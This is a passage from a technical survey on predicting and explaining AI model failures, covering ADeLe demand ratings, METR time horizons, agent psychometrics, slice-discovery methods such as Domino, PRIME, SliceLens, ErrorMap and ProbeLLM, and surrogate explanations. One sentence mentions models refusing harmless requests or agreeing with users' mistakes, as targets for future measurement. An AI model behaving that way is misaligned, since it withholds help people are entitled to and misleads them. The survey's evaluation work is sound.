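The AUROC differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On new benchmarks, it was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this difference to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

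Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks "with ~88% accuracy". That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. AUROC is not the share of correct predictions, and the AUROC for GPT-4o on new tasks was 0.85.

### Whether the forest is a short explanation

The 19 ratings are readable, but nobody could work through a random forest by hand. The supplement reports how much accuracy simpler versions lose:

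| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, all 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Forest without the three extraneous ratings | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Forest, six most important ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 ratings | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Forest, three extraneous ratings only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Logistic regression multiplies each rating by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A reader could check it with a calculator, so it comes much closer to a short explanation than the forest does. For GPT-4o on new benchmarks, it predicts nearly as well as the forest, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.83. The gap is wider for o1, a newer reasoning model, where logistic regression gets 0.61 and the forest gets 0.71.

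The six most important ratings predict failure on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19. They are knowing what one does and does not know, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. The ranking depends on the model, however. Logical reasoning ranks second for the Llama models but does not make the top ten for the DeepSeek models.

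The three extraneous ratings alone reach an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, so someone could predict many failures from how familiar, long and guessable a question is, without knowing what the model has to think about. But leaving these ratings out of the full set lowers the AUROC by only about 0.01. Unusual and long questions also tend to make higher demands on the other scales, so the two sets of ratings contain much of the same information.

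A single difficulty rating predicts failure less well. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, a forest using that rating had an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new ones. Using the separate scales instead raises AUROC by about 0.11 in both cases. The choice of categories also matters. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals from recalling facts to evaluating arguments, gave an AUROC of only 0.66 on familiar tasks.

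#### A formula for the worked example

The supplement also tests a formula that needs only the abilities and the demands. For each scale, it converts the difference a − d between ability and demand into a probability:

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

It then averages the probabilities, along with the chance of a correct guess. For the question in the preprint's example, the four differences give 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Leaving out guessing, their geometric mean is

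(0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.88)^¼ ≈ 0.52

The formula therefore gives the model a slightly better than even chance of correctly answering a question that the preprint uses as its example of predictable failure, because the model's other three abilities make up for most of its shortfall in the second. The formula would still rank this question as riskier than one with a demand of 2 on the second scale, which gets a 0.74 chance of success, and the AUROC depends only on such rankings.

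Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of averaging the probabilities. The best, which gives the lowest probability slightly less influence than a geometric mean does, had an average AUROC of 0.76. They did not report a version that uses only the weakest scale, although the explanation in the example assumes one. They suspect that relying so heavily on one or a few scales would worsen the predictions. If they are right, failures on real questions usually come from several moderate shortfalls, so attributing a failure to one missing ability would be too simple.

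### Whether the explanation is causal

The preprint claims that the method allows "causal" explanation and supports counterfactual analysis, such as asking what would happen if a model had more of an ability or a question demanded less of it. This is easy to do on paper, where changing the 4 in the example to a 1 removes the predicted failure. The prediction tests do not show whether a real model's failure would also go away.

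Zhou and colleagues rated existing questions, in which demands tend to rise together. The scale for learning and abstraction correlates strongly with those for logical reasoning and critical thinking. A rater might also give a question higher ratings on several scales because it seems hard overall. In either case, a random forest could predict failures from one scale even though another demand caused them.

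A causal test would change one demand while holding the others fixed. To test volume, researchers could adapt the example of the ten additions by asking for one sum, then five, then ten, and checking whether success falls as expected. To test unguessability, they could remove the answer options from a multiple-choice question. It would be harder to raise the demand for logical reasoning without also making the question longer or less typical, but raters could check whether the other levels had stayed the same. Until someone runs tests like these, the evidence supports ADeLe as a way to predict failures, but its causal explanations remain hypotheses.

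Comparisons between models are somewhat more informative. Reasoning models had higher abilities than other models in logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also in identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. Large models had more knowledge than small ones. However, the models also differ in their training, and only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds.

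### The models tested and later work

The 15 models were six from OpenAI (Babbage-002 to o1), five Llama models from Meta, and four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. They answered between 10% and 84% of the questions correctly. All are now old, and newer models would probably fail too few of these questions to give useful curves.

Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for questions that the first one rates as 5+, which would leave the old ratings unchanged. In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team acknowledged that models had advanced considerably since the preprint and invited other researchers to help write new versions for agents and for models that handle images.

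The same post uses the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they do. Nine of 14 benchmarks scored 0% for validity, and the best, a collection of science problems called SciBench, scored 40%. One benchmark, named "Reasoning", also required abilities its makers had not listed. A low score on it doesn't show that a model reasons badly, so finding the cause of failures requires ratings of the individual questions.

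Another planned extension covers propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model may refuse a harmless request or agree with a user's mistake even when it could answer correctly. None of the 18 scales would explain such a failure. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the ADeLe study argues that scales for propensities could help test whether models behave as their developers intend, but describes this as future work.

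The OECD published its own set of scales in June 2025, in which experts assign levels directly to AI systems. The ADeLe Team considers its approach more robust because it rates tasks and then fits a model's actual results. Expert-assigned levels may summarise a system well for policymakers, but they can't be tested against individual failures in the same way.

### Task length as a single descriptor

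At the other extreme from 19 ratings is a failure model with only one descriptor, the time that a skilled person needs for the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has people with relevant skills attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve:

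p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t. The *time horizon* h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b determines how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer.

The ADeLe Team points out that METR's descriptor resembles ADeLe's volume scale. The main difference is that METR times people on many of the tasks, so its descriptor has a measured connection to human performance that ADeLe's levels lack.

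On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine the whole curve. At 27 minutes the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (289/27)^b = 4, which gives b = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.585. For a working day of eight hours, or 480 minutes,

p(480) = 1 / (1 + (480/289)^0.585) ≈ 0.43

So the curve predicts success on about 43% of eight-hour tasks, and on about 71% of one-hour tasks.

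On this curve, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. This decline is gradual enough that length is a weak guide to individual failures. Suppose the model attempts two tasks, one twice as long as the other, and fails exactly one. According to the curve, the failed task is the longer one in only 60% of such cases. Even if one task is almost eleven times as long, like the tasks of 289 and 27 minutes, the figure rises only to 80%.

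The curve gives any two tasks of equal length the same chance of success. Four hours of searching through log files and four hours of designing an algorithm probably cause different failures, but a single number can't show which one a model handles badly. It also doesn't explain why the model fails on longer tasks. They contain more steps at which something can go wrong, but they may also require rarer knowledge or better planning.

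The ADeLe results suggest that other descriptors would help, but ADeLe uses written questions, which vary less in length than METR's tasks. Volume ranked seventh in importance for Llama models, tenth for OpenAI models, and outside the top ten for DeepSeek models. These rankings may understate its effect, because other ratings rise with volume and can partly substitute for it.

#### Why the measure has reached its ceiling

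To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks of about that length. Long tasks are expensive to build and time, so the set has few of them. Suppose it had only ten eight-hour tasks, and that b stayed at 0.585. A model that solved six of them would have a horizon of 16 hours. One more success would raise it to 34 hours, and another to 86. A single flawed task could change the result more than a real improvement in the model.

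METR has had to deal with both problems. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it revised its tasks, and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes although the model had not changed. By May 2026, it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. So the descriptor still applies to the strongest models, but METR lacks the tasks needed to fit their curves.

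### Predicting which coding tasks agents will solve

*Agent Psychometrics*, by Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), aims to use richer task descriptions to predict programming agents' results without running the agents. These results are expensive to collect, since one agent's run through SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500 on average.

They started from item response theory, which testing organisations use for exams such as the SAT. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β, both estimated from past results, and predicts success with probability σ(θ − β). It can't say anything about a new problem, because nobody has results from which to estimate β. Ge and colleagues therefore proceeded in two steps:

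1. They estimated the difficulty of existing tasks from the public results of many agents.
2. They fitted a weighted sum of task features to those difficulties, and used it to predict β for tasks that they had held out.

The features came from the problem description, the existing code, the reference solution and the tests that check it. A language model rated each task on 15 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge it takes and how easy it is to check the result. Ge and colleagues also tried embeddings of the text. They obtained these AUROCs on held-out tasks:

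| What the predictor uses | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate only | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Agent's ability and embeddings | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Agent's ability and ratings | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Agent's ability, ratings and embeddings | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Difficulties fitted with the held-out results | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

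GSO is a benchmark in which agents have to make programs run faster. The last row is an upper bound for this kind of model because it uses the results that the others have to predict.

The first row shows that these figures are not directly comparable with ADeLe's. Ge and colleagues pool results from strong and weak agents, so a predictor can reach 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified without any information about the tasks. Only the increase from 0.72 to 0.84 comes from information about the tasks.

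Predictions from the ratings scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, two benchmarks kept entirely out of training, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for the model's average success rate. Adding embeddings made the predictions worse on both. As with ADeLe, ratings carried over to new benchmarks better than features that nobody had defined in words.

#### What the solution and the tests add

Ratings based on the problem description alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified. Adding the code, the solution and the tests raised it to 0.85 in this comparison, but the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was only 0.01. A bug with a short report can take a lot of work to fix, and the solution may show this, for example if the fix involves many files.

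Benchmark designers can use these extra features because they already have a solution and tests for each task. A programmer who wants to know whether an agent will fix a new bug has neither, so the lower figures are the realistic ones for that purpose.

Ratings of the tests may identify unfair tests as well as hard tasks. OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Verified that require a function name the description omits. Almost every agent fails such a test, so the task's estimated difficulty is high, and a rating that detects the omission will look like a good predictor of failure.

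Ge and colleagues make more cautious causal claims than those in the ADeLe preprint. They describe their experiments as predictive, and say they can't tell whether the solution and tests make a task hard or only expose a difficulty already in the description. They suggest building pairs of tasks that differ in one respect, which would answer the question for features that can be changed separately.

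#### Separating the model from its tools

An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model instructions and tools. Ge and colleagues gave each part its own ability and added the two together. If a model has an ability of 1.5 and its scaffold 0.5, the chance of success on a task of difficulty 3 is σ(2 − 3), or 27%. Replacing the scaffold with one of ability 1.0 raises the chance to 38%.

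This let them predict results for untested combinations, as long as both parts had appeared separately in other agents. The AUROC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to the upper bounds of 0.95 and 0.94. A predictor that used only each task's average success rate reached 0.85 and 0.84, so most of this accuracy came from knowing which tasks were hard.

They also used the sum as a starting estimate for a new agent, then refined it by running the agent on the most informative tasks. Before any runs, the estimate was as good as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer helped.

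The model gives each task one difficulty for all agents, so it ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent. This seriously limits how well it can explain failures. If one agent is bad at database problems and another at graphics, the model can't represent the difference, and predicts that both will fail on the tasks that most agents fail. ADeLe can represent such differences in principle, because each language model gets its own forest. But Zhou and colleagues tested their forests on one model at a time, and did not report how well the forests identify questions that one model fails and another answers correctly.

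## Clustering failures and naming the clusters

Rating scales cover only the demands that someone thought of beforehand. When nobody knows which properties matter, an investigator can group failures that look alike and then work out what each group has in common. Researchers call this slice discovery and use it mostly for images, recordings and free text, where the metadata often leaves out the property that matters.

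Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and some models have learned to rely on the drain. They therefore tend to miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. "No drain" would be a good descriptor of these failures, but X-ray datasets often don't record drains, in which case no search over recorded properties could find it.

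### How Domino works

Domino is now an old method, but most later ones either build on it or react against it. It has three steps:

1. Embed the images with a network such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to place both in the same space. A photo of a racing car then lies near the words "racing car".
2. Group the images by what they show and by how the classifier did on them.
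3. Name each group with the nearest phrase from a list of thousands.

The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. It looks for the groups that make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction and j a group. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the image's content.

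Suppose a classifier missed the car in a photo that lies exactly between two equally large groups of car photos. The classifier misses 10% of the cars in group A and 70% of those in group B. With γ = 0, errors don't matter and the photo has a 50% probability of belonging to each group. With γ = 1, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of B, a probability of 88%, and with γ = 2 they are 49 to 1, a probability of 98%. A higher γ gives groups with more consistent errors, but the images in them may look less alike.

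To name a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its images, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of racing cars would probably be "car". Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports that Domino found a standard image classifier did badly on racing cars and on photos taken inside cars. But the naming step compares a group with the rest of its class rather than comparing failures with similar successes, so the phrase describes what the photos look like, which may not be why the classifier failed on them.

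### Testing Domino on known weaknesses

Nobody has a full list of a real classifier's weaknesses, so it is hard to know what a search has missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore created 1,235 test settings, each with a weakness they had planted. They used photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity that already had detailed labels, and hid the relevant labels from Domino. Some settings used a real classifier whose accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted slice. A real classifier may also have other weaknesses, which Domino would get no credit for finding, so the other settings used simulated predictions with the remaining errors scattered at random.

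There were three kinds of weakness. For photos, the researchers also checked how often Domino's list of phrases had the slice's name, or a synonym, at the top:

| Kind of slice | How the researchers created it | Name ranked first | Name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass made up only 1–10% of its class | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | The class usually appeared together with another property | 41.0% | 55.4% |
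| Noisy labels | 1–30% of the labels in a subclass were wrong | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Domino found 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photos alone, it named 35% of the slices correctly, counting synonyms, though summaries usually omit these qualifications. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that Domino still missed more than 60% of the slices. Real weaknesses may be harder to find, since every planted slice matched a label people had already thought of.

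The scoring was also lenient because it used precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten top-ranked images that belong to the planted slice. A method could score perfectly with ten photos of racing cars and still leave out hundreds of others.

With real photo classifiers, general-purpose embeddings beat the classifiers' own internal ones by nearly 15 points in precision-at-10. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them, but one that fails on a rare kind of image may never have learned to distinguish that kind from others. CLIP did no better than an embedding trained without captions on the real photo classifiers, although it was 9 points better with simulated predictions.

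A much simpler method, which sorts images only by true label and prediction, beat the mixture model on the correlation slices. For example, it puts every photo the classifier wrongly labelled "bird" in one group. If the classifier has learned to associate birds with sky, most of those photos will show an empty sky anyway.

### Naming first and searching second

PRIME, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, reverses the order by tagging every photo first and then looking for small sets of tags shared by photos on which the classifier does badly. In the main experiment, a set counted only if at least 30 photos had all its tags.

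Every tag also had to contribute. Dropping one tag from a pair had to raise accuracy by at least 10 points, and dropping one from a set of three had to raise it by at least 5. The tags "hang", "branch" and "black", discussed earlier for photos of apes, easily meet this requirement. The rule keeps descriptions short and removes tags that appear only by coincidence.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested the tags separately from the original photos. They used ChatGPT to turn sets of tags into captions and an image generator to make 50 new photos from each caption. The classifier did worse on the new photos for hard groups than on those for easy groups. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative about the failures, although the generator may also render some captions badly.

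The two orders have different weaknesses. Domino can group photos by a property that nobody listed, but a group may mix several properties, and its name may fit only some of the photos. With PRIME, every photo in a group has all the tags in the group's name, provided the tagger is right. But PRIME can't find a property the tagger has no tag for, and it discards rare tags. It also looks for tags whose presence lowers accuracy, so it would have trouble finding that a model fails on X-rays without a drain. A set of tags also can't express how objects relate. For example, "bicycle" and "person" describe both a person riding a bicycle and a person standing in front of one.

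### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A group of failures is useful only if it leads people to a correct belief about the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with a classifier that identifies everyday objects in photos. They chose five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and used only photos that contained them, so every failure was an object the classifier had missed.

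For each object, the study used four groups of photos from Domino, four from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and four of randomly chosen failures. This gave 40 groups from the two algorithms and 20 random groups as a baseline. The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. Each worked through 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them.

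For each group, a participant saw 20 photos with the failures marked and wrote a hypothesis describing the kind of photo on which the classifier does badly. Participants also ticked the photos that fitted their description and rated how hard it was to write. Three people described each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses on a new sample of photos. They used CLIP to rank photos of the object by how well they matched a description, then selected by hand up to 40 that really did match. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these photos was more than 20 points lower than on typical photos of the object. They found at least 15 matching photos for only 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and left out the rest.

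| Source of the group | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

For the share of correct hypotheses, only the difference between Domino and random failures was statistically significant. Even people shown random failures proposed a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, and Domino roughly doubled that share. However, the participants wrote the descriptions themselves, so the 73% reflects Domino's groups, not its automatic names. The study also covered only one classifier.

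#### Why a clear pattern can mislead

Earlier studies had often judged a slice by its coherence, meaning how well a single description fits its images. Johnson and colleagues found that coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. For slices from the two algorithms, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos. The correlation between the number of photos a hypothesis fitted and its correctness was only 0.06.

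Suppose a classifier misses 30% of all giraffes and the same share of the 200 giraffes that stand behind trees, which is 60 giraffes. An algorithm that looks for similar failures could pick 20 of these 60, and a person would then see 20 missed giraffes, all behind trees. The description "giraffes behind trees" would fit every photo, even though the trees don't affect the classifier's error rate. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms do something like this, because they are designed to return groups with many errors and may leave out similar images that the classifier got right.

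People also described the same photos differently. All three participants agreed on a description for only 25% of the 40 slices, such as "broccoli on pizza", and gave three different descriptions for 30%. This problem is different from disagreement between raters, because any two people can probably agree on whether a photo shows broccoli on pizza but may not agree that this is what 20 photos have in common.

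Several participants said they would have liked to see how the classifier did on other photos. One wanted to retrieve more photos while writing a description, to see how good it was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let users test a hypothesis immediately and should look for photos that contradict it.

### SliceLens and descriptions that come with a check

SliceLens, a method from Apple, has such a check built in. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SliceLens*, designed it for tasks where a model has to find each object in a photo. A detector may find nine bicycles and miss the tenth because someone is standing in front of it, so a description of the whole photo would be too coarse. SliceLens works in four steps:

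1. A language model reads a short description of the task and suggests where the detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night".
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes individual objects in a sample of photos. The language model turns these descriptions into more specific suggestions, such as "bicycle obscured by a person".
3. The vision-language model estimates the probability that each object fits a suggestion.
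4. The program keeps a suggestion only if errors become more common as this probability rises.

In the researchers' example, "bicycle obscured by a person" passes the last step, but "bicycle at night" doesn't, because the detector made fewer errors on the bicycles that best matched that description. Someone who saw only a few missed bicycles at night could easily have concluded the opposite.

The older benchmarks had become too easy for a useful comparison. On two of them, Domino already scored 1.00 and 0.90 in precision-at-10, though on a harder one, NICO++, it scored about 0.25 and SliceLens between 0.64 and 0.69. The SliceLens team therefore built a new benchmark, FeSD, from the errors of several models on more than 12,000 photos. Experts defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to them. On the object detection slices, SliceLens had a precision-at-10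 of 0.73, compared with 0.31 for a tag-based method and 0.28 for a clustering-based one. The team had adapted both from methods for whole images.

However, FeSD is cleaner than real data. For every object outside the 42 slices, the researchers replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer, so every remaining error belonged to a slice. Real models also make scattered errors that fit no pattern, which would make the slices harder to find.

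A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the names by judging whether each suggestion was related to one of the experts' slices. It accepted 74% of SliceLens's 102 suggestions, and these covered 90% of the experts' slices. The tag-based method got 54% and 57%, although it tried almost 39,000 combinations of tags. But "related to" is a loose standard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also writes SliceLens's suggestions, so it could well favour its own way of describing things.

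The researchers also trained a detector further, with extra weight on photos that probably showed a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on bicycle photos. This suggests that the detector was weak on partly hidden bicycles. However, the weighting method may explain part of the gain. To rule this out, the researchers would have to give the same extra weight to a random group of bicycle photos.

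### ErrorMap and kinds of mistakes

Language models give more evidence about why they failed than image classifiers do, because their answers often show the steps that led to a mistake. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, argue that an explanation should use this evidence and not only the skills the question requires. A model that gets a differential equation wrong may be bad at differential equations, but it may also have misread the question or made an arithmetic error.

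The ErrorMap method gives a language model the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. The language model lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error it finds. In a second stage, a language model merges the labels into broader categories over several rounds and assigns each failure to one of them.

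Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to a sample of 7,049 failures from 83 models on 35 datasets. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The most common are logical reasoning errors, followed by answers that leave out something the question asked for, a type of failure they say has received little attention. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors were problems such as miscalculation, miscounting or missing parts of the answer, which had little to do with reasoning. Most of the models they name, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so the proportions may differ for current ones.

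The categories covered 95.2% of the failures. Another language model compared the category assigned to a failure with one other category picked at random, and preferred the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is much weaker than it sounds. If each failure had one better-fitting category among the 16 others, the random pick would be that category only one time in 16. The assigned category could then win 94% of the comparisons while being wrong in every case.

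More reassuringly, ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors had similar proportions to one done by hand for the MMLU-Pro benchmark. But the two analyses could still disagree about many of the individual errors.

#### A label is not yet a descriptor

"Computation error" describes a kind of mistake, so nobody can apply the label until the model has answered. Developers can use it to decide what to fix, but users can't use it to identify risky questions in advance, as they could with a descriptor. ErrorMap also analyzes only failures, so it can't measure how often the model succeeds on similar questions.

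Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and makes a unit conversion error on 40 of them. The label "unit conversion error" can be used to measure how common the mistake is. Suppose also that 100 of the questions mix miles and kilometres, and that these account for 30 of the 40 errors. The error rate is then 30% on questions with mixed units and about 1% on the others. "Mixes miles and kilometres" is therefore a descriptor, and it predicts this mistake with an AUROC of 0.84. The label would separate the same errors perfectly, but only because someone assigns it after seeing the errors.

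Labels can still help with finding descriptors. If mixed units cause conversion errors and long lists of instructions cause incomplete answers, a failure model that predicts all errors together may fail to distinguish the two patterns. An investigator could use ErrorMap's categories to group the failures and look for descriptors of each group, perhaps among the ADeLe ratings, though some groups may have too few failures to analyse.

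### ProbeLLM and the edges of a failure

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses successes. It defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern in how a model fails, not merely in what the questions are about. Its program writes new questions, works out the answers using web searches and Python code, and keeps the questions whose answers it can verify. It either moves to a new topic or slightly changes an existing question to see whether the model fails again.

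To divide its effort between possible questions to build on, the program uses a tree search of the kind found in game-playing programs. It gives each branch a score and follows the highest:

score = p + β √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of tries in the branch, p is the share of them that failed, N is the number of tries in the larger branch it belongs to, and β sets how much the program favours branches it has hardly explored. Suppose β is 0.5 and N is 20. A branch with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.6 + 0.5 √(3.0/10), or about 0.87. A branch with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 0.5 + 0.5 √(3.0/2), or about 1.11. The program therefore explores the second branch next, although its failure rate so far is lower.

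Once the program has enough failures, GPT-5.2 writes a short account of each error. The program embeds this account together with the question, so that clusters reflect the kind of mistake as well as the topic. To describe each cluster, a language model receives a few typical failures and several from the cluster's edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the model under study answered correctly. This comparison helps to show where the failures stop, and a description must reflect that boundary to predict anything.

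Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, starting from questions in five benchmarks. ProbeLLM found 19 clusters of failures for Llama-3.1-8B and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4 and 2 among their failures on the existing benchmarks. Each question cost less than ten cents on average to generate and check, whether or not the model failed on it.

The models failed on between 31% and 90% of the generated questions, depending on the model and benchmark. These rates are a poor guide to how often users would see a failure, because ProbeLLM looks for questions that the models get wrong. For the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures were noise that belonged to no cluster, so they still have no description.

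Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and found the failure modes coherent and useful for diagnosis. Given the results of Johnson and colleagues, coherence isn't enough. A stricter test would be to give the descriptions to people who haven't seen the failures, ask them to write new questions that fit the descriptions, and check whether the model fails on these more often than on similar questions that don't fit.

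### Asking a person during the search

A person can also help while the groups are forming. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) begins with two mistakes by GPT-5. When asked to say in one word whether London or Montreal is further north, it answered Montreal. When asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, it answered south. Perhaps the model associates cold places with the north. In active slice discovery, a program proposes the second mistake as a possible match for the first, and a person confirms whether they belong together.

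The program uses each of the person's answers to train a small classifier that recognises members of the slice from a language model's internal state. It then asks the person about the examples on which this classifier is least certain, because these are usually more informative than random ones.

The researchers tried this on a collection of online comments, using internal states from Llama-3.1-8B and existing labels in place of the person. The slices included comments that mention women or Christians and comments that readers had marked "disagree" or "sad". On the "disagree" slice, the best version classified 85.8% of test comments correctly using 250 of the 12,504 available labels, or 2%.

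That version needed careful tuning, and a simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%. Accuracy is also only meaningful relative to the size of the slice, because if a slice contains a fifth of the comments, a program that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. The simpler classifier needed only a few hundred labels for slices that mention a particular group, where the comments tend to share certain words. For "disagree" and "sad", it improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

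People had defined all these slices beforehand, so the experiment shows that a program can learn a known group from few examples, not that it can discover an unknown one. The program also doesn't name the group. A person who confirms 250 examples has defined a slice by its members, but until someone describes it, other people can apply it only by running the classifier.

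## Surrogate models and feature attribution

Surrogate models and feature attribution start from the black-box predictor, whereas clustering starts from its failures. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the predictor, and feature attribution divides the predictor's outputs among the input features. Researchers developed both methods mainly to explain outputs, so explaining failures requires adapting them.

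### Global surrogates and the errors they miss

A global surrogate is one small model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features, that imitates a predictor on every kind of input. The investigator runs the predictor on many inputs and trains the small model on the predictor's outputs instead of the true labels. This requires no labelled data, so the investigator can use a very large number of inputs. Investigators usually measure success by agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same output.

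A surrogate can have high agreement with a predictor even if it reproduces none of the predictor's failures. Suppose that a predictor is right on 950 of 1,000 inputs. A surrogate that always gives the true answer agrees with it 95% of the time but reproduces none of its 50 errors. Another surrogate might copy all 50 errors but differ from the predictor on 100 of the inputs that it got right. This second surrogate agrees only 90% of the time, but it could help predict failures, and the first could not. A surrogate trained in the usual way will probably lean towards the true answers, because they make up most of its training data.

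Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to surrogates in general on similar grounds. She argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who can't tell which 10% can't trust it. The problem may be worse for explanations of failures, since all of the model's errors could lie in that 10%.

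A surrogate can also agree with a model while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model can't fit a nonlinear dependence on age, so it may use race, which is correlated with age, to reduce the error.

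To explain failures, the investigator should train the small model on the predictor's errors, labeling each case 1 if the predictor was wrong and 0 if it was right. These labels require true answers, so there will usually be less data. The small model should be scored by AUROC, because accuracy is still misleading. In this example the predictor is right 95% of the time, so a failure model that never predicts a failure would also be 95% accurate.

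### LIME and the fit around one input

A local surrogate imitates the predictor only in the neighbourhood of one input, where even a complicated model may behave simply. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It has four steps:

1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photo.
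2. Make many copies with random parts removed, and run the predictor on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few parts to the predictor's outputs on the copies.

The linear model g is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ exp(−D(z)²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the predictor's output on copy z, D(z) is the distance of z from the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

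The width σ can change the explanation. Suppose a predictor outputs 1 only if a message contains two particular words, and 0 otherwise. If σ is so small that the version missing both words hardly counts, the best linear fit gives each word a weight of 1. If all four versions of the message count equally, each word gets 0.5. Neither fit shows that the words matter only together. The random choice of versions also adds some variation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty.

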